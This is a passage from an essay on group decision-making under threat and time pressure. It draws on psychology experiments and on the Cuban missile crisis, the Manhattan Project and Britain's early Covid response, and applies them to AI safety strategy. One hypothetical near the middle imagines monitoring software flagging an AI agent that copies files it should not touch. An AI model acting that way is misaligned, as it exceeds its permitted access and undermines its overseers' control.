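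Nobody was short of time, so a deadline cannot explain the result. It resembles premature closure, and it occurred without a group or a leader. If AI safety researchers respond in the same way, those who work alone would be at risk too. But the computer showed these students a fixed set of options, and they needed only persistence to check them all. Researchers choosing a strategy have no such list. They also have months to return to the question, so they can revise an impulsive first answer.

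It made no difference whether the students could control the stress. This result counts only slightly against Janis. If hopelessness leads people to stop thinking, uncontrollable stress might be expected to do more harm, but control over a source of stress is not the same as hope of finding a better answer.

The evidence on managers who make large decisions at work is more mixed. In *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, Tait (1986) surveyed executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded a plant in the previous five years, or were planning to. The survey tested the claim in Janis and Mann's conflict model that people are most vigilant under moderate stress. Executives under moderate stress had considered the most sites, but this pattern was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The more stressed executives were, the more they re-examined their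 options and estimated the risks. Stress was unrelated to the number of factors on which they collected information.

Tait gave several reasons for caution about these findings. Executives were recalling their feelings up to five years later, and those whose decisions had gone badly may have remembered more stress than they felt. She had also run enough tests to expect two or three positive results by chance. Having few options may also cause stress, rather than the reverse. An executive may be stressed because there are only two possible sites, and an AI safety researcher who can think of only one plan could likewise have good reason to worry.

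None of these studies tested the effect of low hope, although it is the part of Janis's condition that best distinguishes it from ordinary stress. Tait came close with a questionnaire that asked executives how confident they had been, when they started, that they could find an optimal solution. She meant to include the answers in her measure of stress but dropped the question from the scale. *Coping with serious threat*, the Yale experiment on nuclear war, also leaves the effect untested because its attempt to raise people's hope failed.

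Ben's case therefore remains largely untested. Psychologists have studied people under threat, including those in close-knit groups, but they have hardly studied people under threat who believe there is no better plan than the one in front of them.

### Deference and old habits

Groups could also reach agreement under stress because members defer to whoever is in charge. Many researchers have thought that organisations in a crisis concentrate power at the top. Driskell and Salas describe a study of small airline crews in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a simulated landing. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

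Driskell and Salas tested whether stress increases deference in 78 male students at a United States Navy technical school. Each student worked with a partner who, unknown to him, was a videotaped recording. Some students met a Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others a Seaman Webster, whom they outranked. Students judged which of two chequered patterns contained more white, a question with no clear right answer. The experimenters arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time, and the student then made a final choice. They told some students to expect tear gas in the room during the task, though they never released any, and said that only the student's own score would count for the team.

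Stress made the students more willing to give way. Those with a senior partner gave up their own answer in 59 per cent of disagreements under stress, compared with 43 per cent without it. For those with a junior partner, stress raised the figure from 27 to about 40 per cent. The students who outranked their partner therefore became more willing to give way, when they should have become less willing if stress concentrated power at the top.

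This gives some support to the idea that people under stress agree more. But their agreement wasn't obviously a mistake, since a second opinion is useful when you have no idea of the answer. Driskell and Salas suggest that the students wanted either more information or to share the responsibility. If the same holds in an AI safety organisation, a frightened director would be more open to a junior colleague's doubts, but junior staff who defer more under stress might not voice them. Driskell and Salas also warn that the leader of a large organisation, with many people to choose from, might rely on a few trusted subordinates instead.

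Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued more broadly in 1981 that individuals, groups and organisations under threat take in less information, concentrate control and fall back on what they already know how to do. They called this threat-rigidity. They thought concentrating control could be useful because it gives decisions to the people closest to the organisation's values and goals. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of research on the theory. It found that the theory had become popular with management scholars, who had often strayed from its assumptions and done little to develop it. The review called for research on which threats produce rigidity, under what conditions, and when rigidity is appropriate.

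Rigidity would look different from groupthink in a field as varied as AI safety. Under threat, a team that studies the inner workings of models would do more of that, a campaign group would campaign harder, and a company's safety team would run more of its usual tests. Each might be failing to consider alternatives, but the field would not converge on one strategy. If every organisation were clinging to its own approach, that would be some evidence of rigidity, but it would count against the idea that fear has brought the field into agreement.

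### Making people answer for decisions

If fear does lead groups to agree too easily, making their members accountable for the result may help. Esser describes a 1991 experiment by Marceline Kroon and two colleagues, in which groups of students played prison administrators dealing with a riot and made three decisions. Some students expected to account for the decisions individually, some as a group, and others not at all. Accountable groups found it harder to agree. Their members tried more often to influence one another, had more equal influence, and made better and less risky decisions. The effects were strongest when members were individually accountable.

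In a second experiment, groups ranked applicants to a business school, and the results were less consistent. Accountability led groups of men to share influence more equally, but groups of women shared it most equally when they were not accountable at all. The benefit may therefore depend on who is in the group or what they are deciding.

Kroon's results seem to conflict with those of Turner and colleagues. Having to account for a decision should threaten self-esteem, much as the prospect of an embarrassing tape does, but it improved decisions. The difference may be that the tape threatened the whole group and so gave everyone a reason to defend it, whereas a member who must answer for her own part has a reason to object before the group makes a mistake. None of these experiments tested this explanation, and it does not fully explain the groups that did better when they were accountable only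 as a group.

Kroon and her colleagues also expected accountability to restrain groups that agree because they dread failure, but not groups that agree because they expect a great success. An AI safety team could be either kind. Requiring each member to sign a written judgement of the director's plan might help a team that adopts the plan out of fear, but it might not restrain a team that is sure it has found the solution, because its members might sign enthusiastically.

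### From an embarrassing tape to extinction

These experiments apply most directly to threats like the ones they used. An AI company's safety team might announce a new safeguard, and outsiders might break it within a week. The team then has to decide, in front of its colleagues and the public, whether to repair the safeguard or abandon it. Its members would have an image to protect, roughly as the students facing the camera did, but they would have far more to lose because some of them have probably spent years on the work.

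These findings may not apply to fear of extinction. Turner and colleagues said that their results might not hold for other kinds of threat, such as financial loss. The threat of tear gas was closer to a physical danger, and it made people listen to each other more. But the gas would have been unpleasant rather than deadly, and the students could not have stopped it by doing well. Driskell and Salas thought that groups might behave differently when good work removes the danger. Most AI safety researchers believe that their work can reduce the danger, so their situation is more like that of a crew in an emergency, which the experiment did not reproduce.

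The experiments were also short. A student who felt uneasy in front of the camera may have forgotten about it by that evening. A researcher may live with the thought of extinction for ten years, long enough to get used to it or be worn down by it. Over that time, colleagues who disagree with a team's strategy may leave, and people who like it may join. The team could become much more uniform in this way even if nobody felt pressure to agree in any meeting, and a half-hour experiment cannot detect that.

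A much greater threat also may not have the same effect on a larger scale. Tait pointed out that an experiment that caused real, extreme stress would almost certainly be unethical, so nobody is likely to measure its effects directly. Someone who believes that billions of lives are at stake might become readier to abandon a failed project because she no longer cares whether it makes her look foolish. Or she might find it harder to abandon, because she would have to admit that she had wasted years when they mattered most.

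## Time pressure and the wish to settle a question

A researcher can believe that time is short without being frightened of AI. She might calmly expect AGI in three years and still want to decide this week what to work on so that she can begin. Janis's condition for groupthink does not mention time, although Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, a master's thesis on group decisions, notes that later versions of the theory made time pressure a crucial cause. Experiments that hurry people without threatening them suggest that haste can push groups towards agreement even without fear. It is less clear that expecting AGI in several years hurries people in the same sense.

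### Any answer rather than none

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski studies the need for closure, which is the wish for any firm answer to a question over continued uncertainty. His book *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* (2004) distinguishes it from the wish for a particular answer. A college admissions officer who looks up an applicant's test score wants to know the number, whereas the applicant's mother wants it to be high. Ben, who has built his career on the director's plan, is like the mother. Cora, who expects AGI next year and wants to get started on something, is more like the admissions officer.

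In Kruglanski's theory, the need for closure grows with the benefits of having an answer and the drawbacks of lacking one. A deadline raises it because someone who has to act by Friday benefits from deciding by then. Noise, boredom, tiredness and alcohol should raise it too, because they make thinking harder and an answer lets people stop. The need falls when people enjoy the problem or dread making a serious mistake.

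Short timelines could have two opposite effects on AI safety researchers. They give researchers a reason to decide quickly, but most people who hold them also think a mistake could be catastrophic, which is a reason to keep thinking. According to Kruglanski, fear of error can instead make people accept an answer sooner if it comes from a source they trust completely. A junior researcher who is terrified of choosing badly might adopt the strategy of the person she most admires.

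The need for closure has two phases. Someone who has no opinion yet tends to seize on the first answer that looks good enough, then freeze on it and ignore later evidence. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, trace seizing to a wish to have an answer as soon as possible and freezing to a wish to keep it for as long as possible. The same need can therefore make someone without an opinion easy to persuade and someone who already has one very stubborn.

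In 1993, Kruglanski and two colleagues studied the need for closure, or the wish to settle a question, using two-person mock juries. One juror secretly worked for the experimenters and argued against whatever the other thought. The case was a lawsuit between an airline and a lumber company, and half the participants had read a legal analysis that pointed clearly to one verdict. To raise the need for closure, the experimenters ran a noisy computer printer in the room. The noise made participants who had read the analysis harder to persuade and the others easier to persuade. It also strengthened both groups' wish to reach agreement with the other juror, which is close to what Janis called concurrence-seeking.

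If short timelines raise the need for closure, they should affect newcomers to AI safety differently from people who have held a view for years. A student who has just started to worry about AI might adopt the first well-argued strategy they hear, while a veteran campaigner would become harder to persuade. The field would converge only if most newcomers heard about the same strategy first. If some first met campaigners for a pause and others first met a company's safety team, time pressure would deepen the division. *Why do some people refuse to compromise their positions* found, across five studies with 1,377 participants, that a high need for closure leads people to refuse to compromise on divisive issues. In one study, the researchers used time pressure to raise the need for closure in people on both sides of the abortion debate.

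### Dissent near a deadline

Kruglanski and Donna Webster published four experiments in 1991 on how groups treat a member who disagrees. Only the first used a deadline. In it, groups of Scouts in Tel Aviv had to choose between holding their annual two-week working camp at an established kibbutz with swimming pools and tennis courts and holding it at a new desert settlement without indoor bathrooms. The Scouts were idealistic and overwhelmingly preferred the desert. In each group, the experimenters recruited a member of middling popularity to argue for either the desert or the kibbutz, and measured how the others' opinion of that member changed.

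Some of these members spoke near the start of the discussion and some near the deadline. Others spoke just as late, but the experimenters had postponed the deadline, so they had as much time left as the early speakers. According to Kruglanski, the early dissenters did not lose significant esteem. Those who dissented near the deadline lost the most, and those who dissented late with a postponed deadline lost a substantial amount but significantly less. Timing made no significant difference for members who argued for the popular choice.

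The two kinds of late dissenter spoke after the same amount of discussion, so the difference between them must come from the time remaining. But those whose deadline had been postponed had as much time left as the early dissenters and still lost esteem, so time can't be the whole explanation. The Scouts may have already made up their minds and resented having to start again, or they may have still felt pressure from the original deadline.

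The other three experiments used noise. Students at the University of Maryland, most of whom favoured compulsory drug tests for athletes, gave a dissenter lower ratings in a noisy room than in a quiet one. To test whether noise had just made them irritable, the next experiment allowed some groups to decide by majority vote. Noise lowered the dissenter's ratings only in the groups that had to be unanimous, where the dissenter was delaying the decision. In the last experiment, noise raised the ratings of someone who spoke up for the majority's view.

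The field of AI safety as a whole makes no collective decisions that dissenters could block, so the result for majority voting suggests that it would not treat them this way. The risk is greater in a grant panel that decides by consensus, or an organisation that wants all its staff to sign a joint statement. Letting such a group decide by majority vote might spare dissenters some hostility, but it would also let the majority stop listening to them.

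These experiments measured what people thought of the dissenter, not whether they considered the argument. A later Italian study came closer to measuring pressure to conform. Ten groups divided a bonus among deserving employees. Five were made up of people who scored high on a questionnaire about the need for closure, and five of people who scored low. Members of the high-scoring groups reported more pressure to conform, and observers who watched videotapes without knowing the groups' scores also saw more of it. However, the groups differed in personality, not in how much time they had. *Groups as epistemic providers* (2006), a review of this research, also links a high need for closure to autocratic leadership and resistance to change. Kruglanski and his collaborators did much of the research, and most of the group experiments in his book raised the need for closure with noise or alcohol.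 The evidence that a deadline makes groups reject dissenters therefore comes mainly from the research with Scouts.

### Choosing between two drugs

A group that is impatient with dissent could still make good decisions if its first opinion is usually right. In 1999 the psychologists Janice Kelly and Steven Karau tested how time pressure affects groups whose first opinion is right or wrong. Groups of three played the managers of a drug company and chose which of two cholesterol drugs to sell. The facts as a whole always favoured the same drug, but the experimenters varied which facts each member received.

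- In some groups, every member received all the facts, and most members favoured the better drug from the start.
- In others, only one member knew each of some of the facts that supported the better drug, so members leaned mildly towards the worse one.
- In the rest, this was true of all the facts that supported the better drug, and members leaned strongly towards the worse one.

Psychologists call the last two arrangements hidden profiles. The group can find the best option only if its members share what only they know, but groups usually spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

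Bowman reports that time pressure helped groups that initially preferred the right option and hurt those with a mild preference for the wrong one. Kelly and Karau expected it to do even more harm when the preference for the wrong option was strong, but those groups did slightly better in a hurry. That result only approached statistical significance, and Bowman gives other reasons to doubt it. No group had felt much time pressure, and the experimenters had told the hurried groups to imagine reporting to the company's president, which may have made them more careful.

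Bowman repeated the experiment with 118 groups, all of which had a strong wrong preference. Before the discussion, only 13 per cent of group members chose the better drug from their own fact sheets, compared with 82 per cent of volunteers who read all the facts. The hurried groups had a stopwatch, and only the fastest correct ones entered a draw for cash prizes. The experimenters told the other groups that there was no need to rush, and entered all the correct ones in the draw. Some groups had to discuss the drugs from memory. Others kept their fact sheets, and in some of these groups the facts that only one member knew were underlined on that member's sheet.

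| What members had during the discussion | Correct when hurried | Correct when unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 19% | 20% |
| Fact sheets | 23% | 45% |
| Fact sheets with unique facts underlined | 43% | 71% |

Overall, 16 of the 60 hurried groups and 26 of the 58 unhurried groups chose the better drug, a statistically significant difference. The differences within each row were not significant by the usual standard. Hurried groups talked for less than four minutes on average, while the others talked for about twelve. Hurried groups also reported concentrating more on facts that everyone knew.

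Hurried groups whose sheets underlined what only one member knew did about as well as unhurried groups with plain sheets. The numbers are small, but they suggest that marking this information can partly make up for a lack of time. Before a meeting, an AI safety team might ask everyone to write down one relevant fact that they think nobody else has seen.

Karau had also run a version of the drug task for his doctorate at Purdue University. In *Group interaction and group decision-making*, he found that time pressure worsened decisions only when the wrong preference was strong, the reverse of the 1999 pattern. His result agrees with Bowman's, so haste seems more likely to harm groups with a strong wrong preference than to help them.

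A 1993 experiment by Webster supports Bowman's suspicion about the company president. She gave groups of three orange juice with or without vodka and a hidden profile about candidates for a student office. The more alcohol they drank, the less they mentioned facts that only they knew, and the less often they chose the best candidate. But alcohol made no difference in groups that expected to have to explain their decision. Accountability could also have cancelled the effect of hurry in the 1999 experiment.

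These results matter for AI safety because people in different jobs know different things about a strategy. Suppose a charity is deciding whether to back a new safety test. An engineer knows that the test breaks on larger models, a former official knows that no regulator would accept it, and a manager knows that a rival organisation has abandoned it. If the three discuss a favourable article they have all read and don't mention what each of them alone knows, they will probably fund the test, even if none of them is afraid to disagree.

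### When a hurried style works better

A quick decision can be a good one. In *Vigilant and Hypervigilant Decision Making* (1997), Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas compared two ways of making decisions in a simulated naval radar task. Some people followed the vigilant procedure that Janis and Mann recommended. Others used a hurried style, searching selectively, considering few options and deciding without reviewing them. Those who used the hurried style performed better.

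This result may not contradict Bowman's, although it appears to, because the experimenters asked people to follow a quick procedure rather than making them panic. Someone who deliberately checks only the most informative readings may be calm. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a thorough search is always best, but it does not show that hypervigilance in Janis and Mann's sense helps people decide.

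The tasks also differ. In the drug task, the drugs stay the same however long the group talks, but other people hold the decisive facts, so a group that stops early will probably miss them. A radar operator already has access to the important readings, but he has many contacts to identify and they keep moving while he thinks, so spending longer on one leaves less time for the rest.

*Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on groups, concludes that time pressure generally impairs performance, and argues for distinguishing performance from productivity. In Bowman's figures, for example, the hurried groups made roughly twice as many correct decisions per hour of discussion as the unhurried groups, but more than four times as many wrong ones. Speed is useful when someone faces many decisions and can quickly correct the bad ones, but much less useful to a group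 that must make one large decision and may not learn for years whether it was right.

Karau and Kelly's more general explanation is the Attentional Focus Model, which *Time Pressure and Team Performance* (2004) applies to different types of task. In this model, time pressure narrows attention to whatever stands out most, which helps only if that is what matters and otherwise hurts. As Bowman points out, the model can fit both his result and the 1999 one because it does not specify in advance what a group will notice. This makes it more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

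Choosing a strategy for AI safety looks more like the drug task, because the relevant knowledge is spread among specialists and feedback is slow. But some decisions in the field are closer to the radar screen. If a company's monitoring software flags an AI agent that appears to be copying files it should not touch, the engineer on duty has the relevant log in front of her and can restart the agent if she stops it by mistake, so she may do best to stop it at once. Nobody has varied all these features in a single experiment, so it is an inference that they explain why haste helped in one case and hurt in the other.

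### From a meeting to a timeline

No experiment has tested how people choose a strategy when the deadline is years away, uncertain and repeatedly revised. AGI timelines have all three features, and each makes the researchers' situation less comparable to laboratory experiments.

The pressure in these experiments, like the threats in the earlier ones, was short-lived, and a researcher choosing a strategy has far longer to reconsider. Kruglanski notes that people often reopen a question once the possible harm of having closed it becomes obvious. But tiredness raises the need for closure, and five years of overwork could keep it high. In *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion*, Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues (2015) studied something closer to this chronic pressure in 111 project teams at work, examining whether its effects depend on how well a leader keeps the team organised around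 time. Unlike AI safety researchers, though, a project team usually knows its deadline.

The Scouts, too, knew when their discussion had to end, whereas an AGI timeline is a spread of probabilities over many years. Someone who thinks that AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each coming year should put the chance that it arrives in the next fortnight at less than 1 per cent. That is hardly a reason to skip a fortnight spent comparing strategies. But a researcher might reduce her estimate to a single year, plan around it, and come to feel it as a deadline.

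Forecasts of AGI also change, and they can move in either direction. The closest parallel is the Scouts whose deadline the experimenters postponed. Their results suggest that extra time only partly relieves the pressure, but the experimenters moved the deadline only once. If researchers freeze on their strategies, someone who chose a quick project when she thought AGI was two years away would probably stay with it after revising her estimate to ten, even if a slower project now looks better. One could look for this by asking researchers every year about both their timelines and their projects.

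Greater distance in time may even increase conformity. *Psychological distance enhances* (Bownds, 2012) describes experiments by Alison Ledgerwood and Shannon Callahan on American psychology students. In the first, 67 students learned what the majority thought of a policy that would take effect either soon or in the distant future. The experimenters concluded that distance made people conform more to the group's opinion. If this applies to AI safety researchers, those with long timelines would be more inclined than those with short ones to go along with their colleagues. The evidence is weak, because the students were judging a policy and had no deadline to meet.

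Most importantly, as in Cora's case, the deadline for choosing a strategy differs from the deadline for finishing the work. If a researcher expects AGI in five years and her strategy needs three years to have any effect, she has two years to choose it. If it needs six years, she has to drop it, however quickly she decides. Short timelines can therefore leave people with fewer strategies without making them think less carefully. From outside, this may look like premature closure, because researchers with short timelines will cluster around the few plans that could work in time.

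AI safety researchers do have deadlines like those in the experiments. A funder's application round closes on a Friday, a government consultation ends, or a company has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release the next morning. The experiments suggest that groups facing such deadlines will neglect facts that only one person knows and resent objections that come late. Most of these deadlines would exist even if everyone expected AGI in 2080, so an organisation could reduce their effects without anyone changing their AGI timeline, for example by collecting objections a week before the final meeting.

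## Three expert groups that faced catastrophe and a deadline

President Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis, the scientists of the Manhattan Project and the people who ran Britain's early response to Covid-19 were experts who believed that many lives depended on their work and could not wait until they were sure. Students in an experiment, by contrast, know that nobody will die if their group chooses badly. If a grave threat and little hope of improving on the leader's plan make a group stop examining its options, the effect should appear in these three groups.

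### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. His advisers thought some of the missiles might be ready to fire within two weeks. Bombing the sites could kill Soviet soldiers and start a nuclear war, while leaving the sites alone might invite a worse confrontation later. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

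Janis considered the choice of a blockade in the Cuban missile crisis a model of careful decision-making. Kennedy's advisers considered diplomacy, a blockade, air strikes and an invasion. Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings so that people would speak freely. The advisers split into smaller groups, which wrote out the case for different plans, swapped papers and criticised each other's. Many of these men had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion eighteen months earlier, so they made the more careful decision when they had much more to fear. But they had also learned from the earlier failure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threat.

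Esser reports that, in Clark McCauley's reading, the group quickly decided it needed a tough military response and only then considered carefully what form the response should take. McCauley classed the quick decision as groupthink, and judged that the members had come to believe in it and were not merely hiding their doubts.

Kennedy's recordings of the meetings give McCauley some support. At the first meeting, Kennedy said they were certainly going to take out the missiles. On 20 October Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested offering to withdraw American missiles from Turkey in exchange, and several colleagues attacked him for it. A week later Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw those missiles, and told only a handful of his advisers. An option that most of the group had scorned therefore helped end the crisis. But Kennedy did return to it in time, and Khrushchev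 might not have accepted the bargain without the blockade.

McCauley found six of his eight possible causes of groupthink in the quick decision and five in the careful one. The same people faced the same danger both times, and the deadline was closer when they made the careful decision, so neither the threat nor a shortage of time explains why they took more care over it. A more likely explanation is that the blockade and the air strike each had supporters who wrote out their arguments, whereas hardly anyone argued for responding without force.

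Hope may have mattered too. Once Kennedy stopped insisting on an air strike, the advisers had no plan from their leader to defer to, and each faction thought it could improve on the other's proposal. Few of them seem to have expected much from diplomacy alone. This fits Janis's theory, although nobody asked the advisers at the time how hopeful they were.

### The Manhattan Project without a German bomb

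The Manhattan Project was the secret American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found German papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The work continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that his staff had never pushed harder for speed than in the months after the surrender.

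Holdren writes in the obituary *Retrospective* that the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had doubted from the beginning that his presence was justified. He stayed, unhappily, in case the Germans found a shortcut, and resigned when he learned that they had given up long before. His reason is slightly different in a summary of another interview, held by the online archive Digital Commonwealth. There, he left because he realised the bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. Either discovery would have removed his reason for staying.

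The authorities nearly prevented Rotblat from leaving Los Alamos. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of Pugwash, the disarmament movement he later helped to lead, recounts that security officers had a thick dossier accusing him of spying. They also forbade him to tell his fellow scientists why he was leaving. Like Janis's "mindguards", the security rules kept dissent from the group, and his colleagues never heard that one of them thought the project had lost its justification.

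In his 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project", Rotblat described why other scientists had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and put off debating the bomb's use until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him that the work should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared for their careers. He thought that most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide what to do with the bomb.

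None of these motives is the comfort in agreement that Janis had in mind. People who keep quiet to protect their careers know that they disagree, and Janis did not count deliberate silence as groupthink. The physicist Robert Wilson comes closer to what he meant. Wilson led a division at Los Alamos and had organised a meeting there about the bomb's consequences, yet he later said that the idea of leaving when Germany surrendered had not been in the air, and that he could not understand why he hadn't considered it. But the danger that first drew people to the project had passed by then, so his case looks more like the momentum of a huge effort close to success than like fear.

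There was more dissent about how to use the bomb. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, warned in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust and set off an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the weapon in a desert or on a barren island. In July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until 1 August, and there is no evidence that Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

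The government did consider a demonstration, but Ernest Lawrence, one of its scientific advisers, recalled only about ten minutes' discussion over lunch. Two weeks later he, Oppenheimer and two other senior physicists advised that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". That is nearly a written declaration of low hope in Janis's sense. But they also reported that their colleagues disagreed with one another, which a group trying to appear unanimous would probably not have done.

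The scientists did disagree about using the bomb. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists in July, only 15 per cent wanted to use it in whatever way was most effective militarily. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, although that phrase is vague enough to include an attack. The few people at the top who made the decision agreed with one another, while the scientists below them did not. By July Chicago had also finished most of its work, and its scientists had time to think about the consequences, while Los Alamos was racing to prepare a test.

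An AI researcher could end up in Rotblat's position if he joins a company to help it reach AGI before a more reckless rival, and the rival then drops out. His employer will have other reasons to continue, some of them good, and his own work will be at its most interesting. He would be wise to decide in advance what news would make him stop, and to tell a colleague.

### Britain and Covid-19

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020. The government ordered a national lockdown on 23 March. In between, it tried to slow the spread of the virus but not to stop it. Two parliamentary committees called this policy a serious error in the House of Commons report *Coronavirus* (2021). They wrote that the consensus between scientific advisers and government "indicates a degree of groupthink that was present at the time", and that Britain was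 less open than it should have been to other countries' approaches. They called the policy "fatalistic" because in practice it accepted that most people would catch the virus.

The advisers had considered suppression. On 13 March the 23 participants in a SAGE meeting agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak, since it would spread again once people resumed normal life. They had a point, and Britain did have a second wave. But the committees thought the advisers had undervalued delay, which even with a second peak would have given scientists time to develop vaccines and treatments and the government time to build a testing system.

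They also studied some options less than others. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her report as chair of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2025) quotes the epidemiologist John Edmunds on why modellers were slow to work out the effects of a lockdown in detail. He said it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable, so the modellers spent less time on them in early March than they should have. Such a judgement can be self-fulfilling, because ministers are unlikely to choose a policy that nobody has worked out, and advisers may take the lack of interest as proof that they were right not to study it. Someone in AI safety who never studies how governments could enforce a pause, because they think one is politically impossible, would be making the same mistake.

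This is low hope in Janis's sense, since the advisers saw little prospect of a better plan than managed spread. There is less evidence that officials felt a high threat, even though ministers approved a worst-case planning assumption of 820,000 deaths at the end of January. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, a statement on her findings, Hallett said that all four UK governments had failed to grasp the scale of the danger, and called February "a lost month". In Janis and Mann's terms, officials who think they are well prepared will carry on as they are without much anxiety.

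Fear seems to have ended the agreement. In the week of 9 March, new figures showed the epidemic approaching the worst case. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, told the House of Commons committees that on the evening of Friday 13 March he and two colleagues concluded that the official plan was leading to disaster. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, came in to say that she thought so too. The committees describe several people having "simultaneous epiphanies". On 16 March SAGE called for further measures as soon as possible, and the lockdown came a week later.

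The fatalism predated the pandemic. According to the BBC's account of the Inquiry's first report, which covered those earlier years, Britain had planned for a mild disease whose spread was inevitable. According to The Independent's summary of the same report, advisory groups at the time lacked the freedom to dissent, and "groupthink" often undermined their advice. If so, the assumption that spread was inevitable took hold when nobody was under much stress, and the officials of 2020 inherited it.

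The committees say that many governments in Europe and North America made the same early error, though Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and France all locked down before Britain. A shared way of planning for influenza is a simpler explanation than separate cases of groupthink among advisers in each capital. Some East Asian governments acted faster, and the committees thought that British planners had failed to learn from earlier outbreaks of SARS and MERS, two other coronavirus diseases.

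People inside the British government who doubted the plan describe a reluctance to trust their own judgment, rather than a wish to agree. Cummings said he had been "incredibly frightened" of persuading the prime minister to change course and being wrong, because everyone was telling him that the alternative would be far worse by winter. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, suspected that people without symptoms could spread the virus, but didn't feel able to overrule a global scientific consensus on instinct. Both men have reputations to defend, but their accounts fit Kruglanski's suggestion that fear of error can make people lean on an authority they trust. The difficulty they describe is also reasonable, since a minister who overrules his scientists whenever he has a hunch will usually be wrong.

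Hallett criticised SAGE less than the committees had. She found that its minutes left out minority opinions, and quoted the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who said that reporting the majority view might have given "an impression of groupthink". The chief scientific and medical advisers tried to convey the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister in person. She concluded that the consensus procedure had worked well on balance, though it caused perhaps two days' delay, and recommended that future minutes state how confident the group is. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) in defence of SAGE argued that "consensus" meant an accurate summary of current knowledge, and that some witnesses had misunderstood the term.

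She was more critical of how SAGE chose its members. Its organisers tended to invite people they already knew, and two London institutions dominated the modelling group. This resembles the complaint about the summit of AI safety leaders, and stress isn't needed to explain either case.

More dissent did not lead to better decisions later that year. On 20 September 2020 the prime minister met scientists who opposed the prevailing advice, and the government then declined to impose the short "circuit breaker" lockdown that its official advisers had recommended. Hallett says the government repeated its earlier failings. She thinks a circuit breaker that month might have shortened or even prevented the second national lockdown in November, though the committees had thought it impossible to know.

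### Threat, time and hope taken separately

In these cases, greater threat did not go with a failure to consider alternatives. Kennedy's advisers chose the blockade carefully while they feared nuclear war, and British officials re-examined their course when they became properly afraid. The Los Alamos scientists kept to theirs after the original danger had gone. The best evidence against this pattern is the quick decision McCauley describes, which Kennedy's advisers made within hours or days of learning about the missiles. Fear may push people towards a tough response at first and then, if they have a few days, make them check it.

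How these groups used their time mattered more than how much they had. Kennedy's group wrote out arguments and counter-arguments within a week. The British government had two months, but according to Cummings it still had no lockdown plan on 14 March, when he told the prime minister that a lockdown was necessary. It then had to improvise. Hallett found that none of the UK's four governments had looked hard enough at the harm a lockdown would do, though she thought that by then they had no choice but to impose one.

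Esser and a colleague studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. They coded statements in the official accident report as signs for or against groupthink. Signs of groupthink outnumbered signs against it two to one overall, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before the launch. The deadline could have caused that rise, but so could the accident investigators' interest in the final day.

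Low hope of a better option fits the cases best. Kennedy's advisers examined force in detail and diplomacy much less, the four physicists saw no acceptable alternative to bombing Japan, and SAGE's modellers neglected a policy they thought politicians would reject. But the evidence for low hope in each case is largely that people didn't pursue the alternative, which is also what low hope is supposed to explain. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to ask people what they expect of an option before they decide whether to investigate it. The four physicists may also have been right, since historians still disagree about whether a demonstration would have persuaded Japan to surrender.

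### Judging decisions by how they ended

The missile crisis counts as a success because there was no war, but the group's care was only part of the reason war was avoided. On 27 October, American ships were dropping small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to one crew member, the submarine's captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer helped talk him out of it. If he had fired, historians might have listed the blockade among the great fiascos and cited the president's opening remark and the treatment of Stevenson as symptoms of groupthink, even though the advisers' discussions would have been the same.

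Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The House of Commons committees wrote that in hindsight Britain's gradual approach "seems a dubious and risky assumption", and several of their harshest judgements begin with similar references to hindsight. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs that the figures showing cases doubling every three days became available only in mid-March. The BBC, reporting on the Inquiry's findings, likewise said that the experts did not know how widely the virus had spread by 12 March. To the extent that this is true, they lacked information more than independence of mind. The committees blame that lack of information partly on Britain's failure to build up testing.

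The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling that estimated locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. The true figure may be higher or lower, and nobody making the decision had it.

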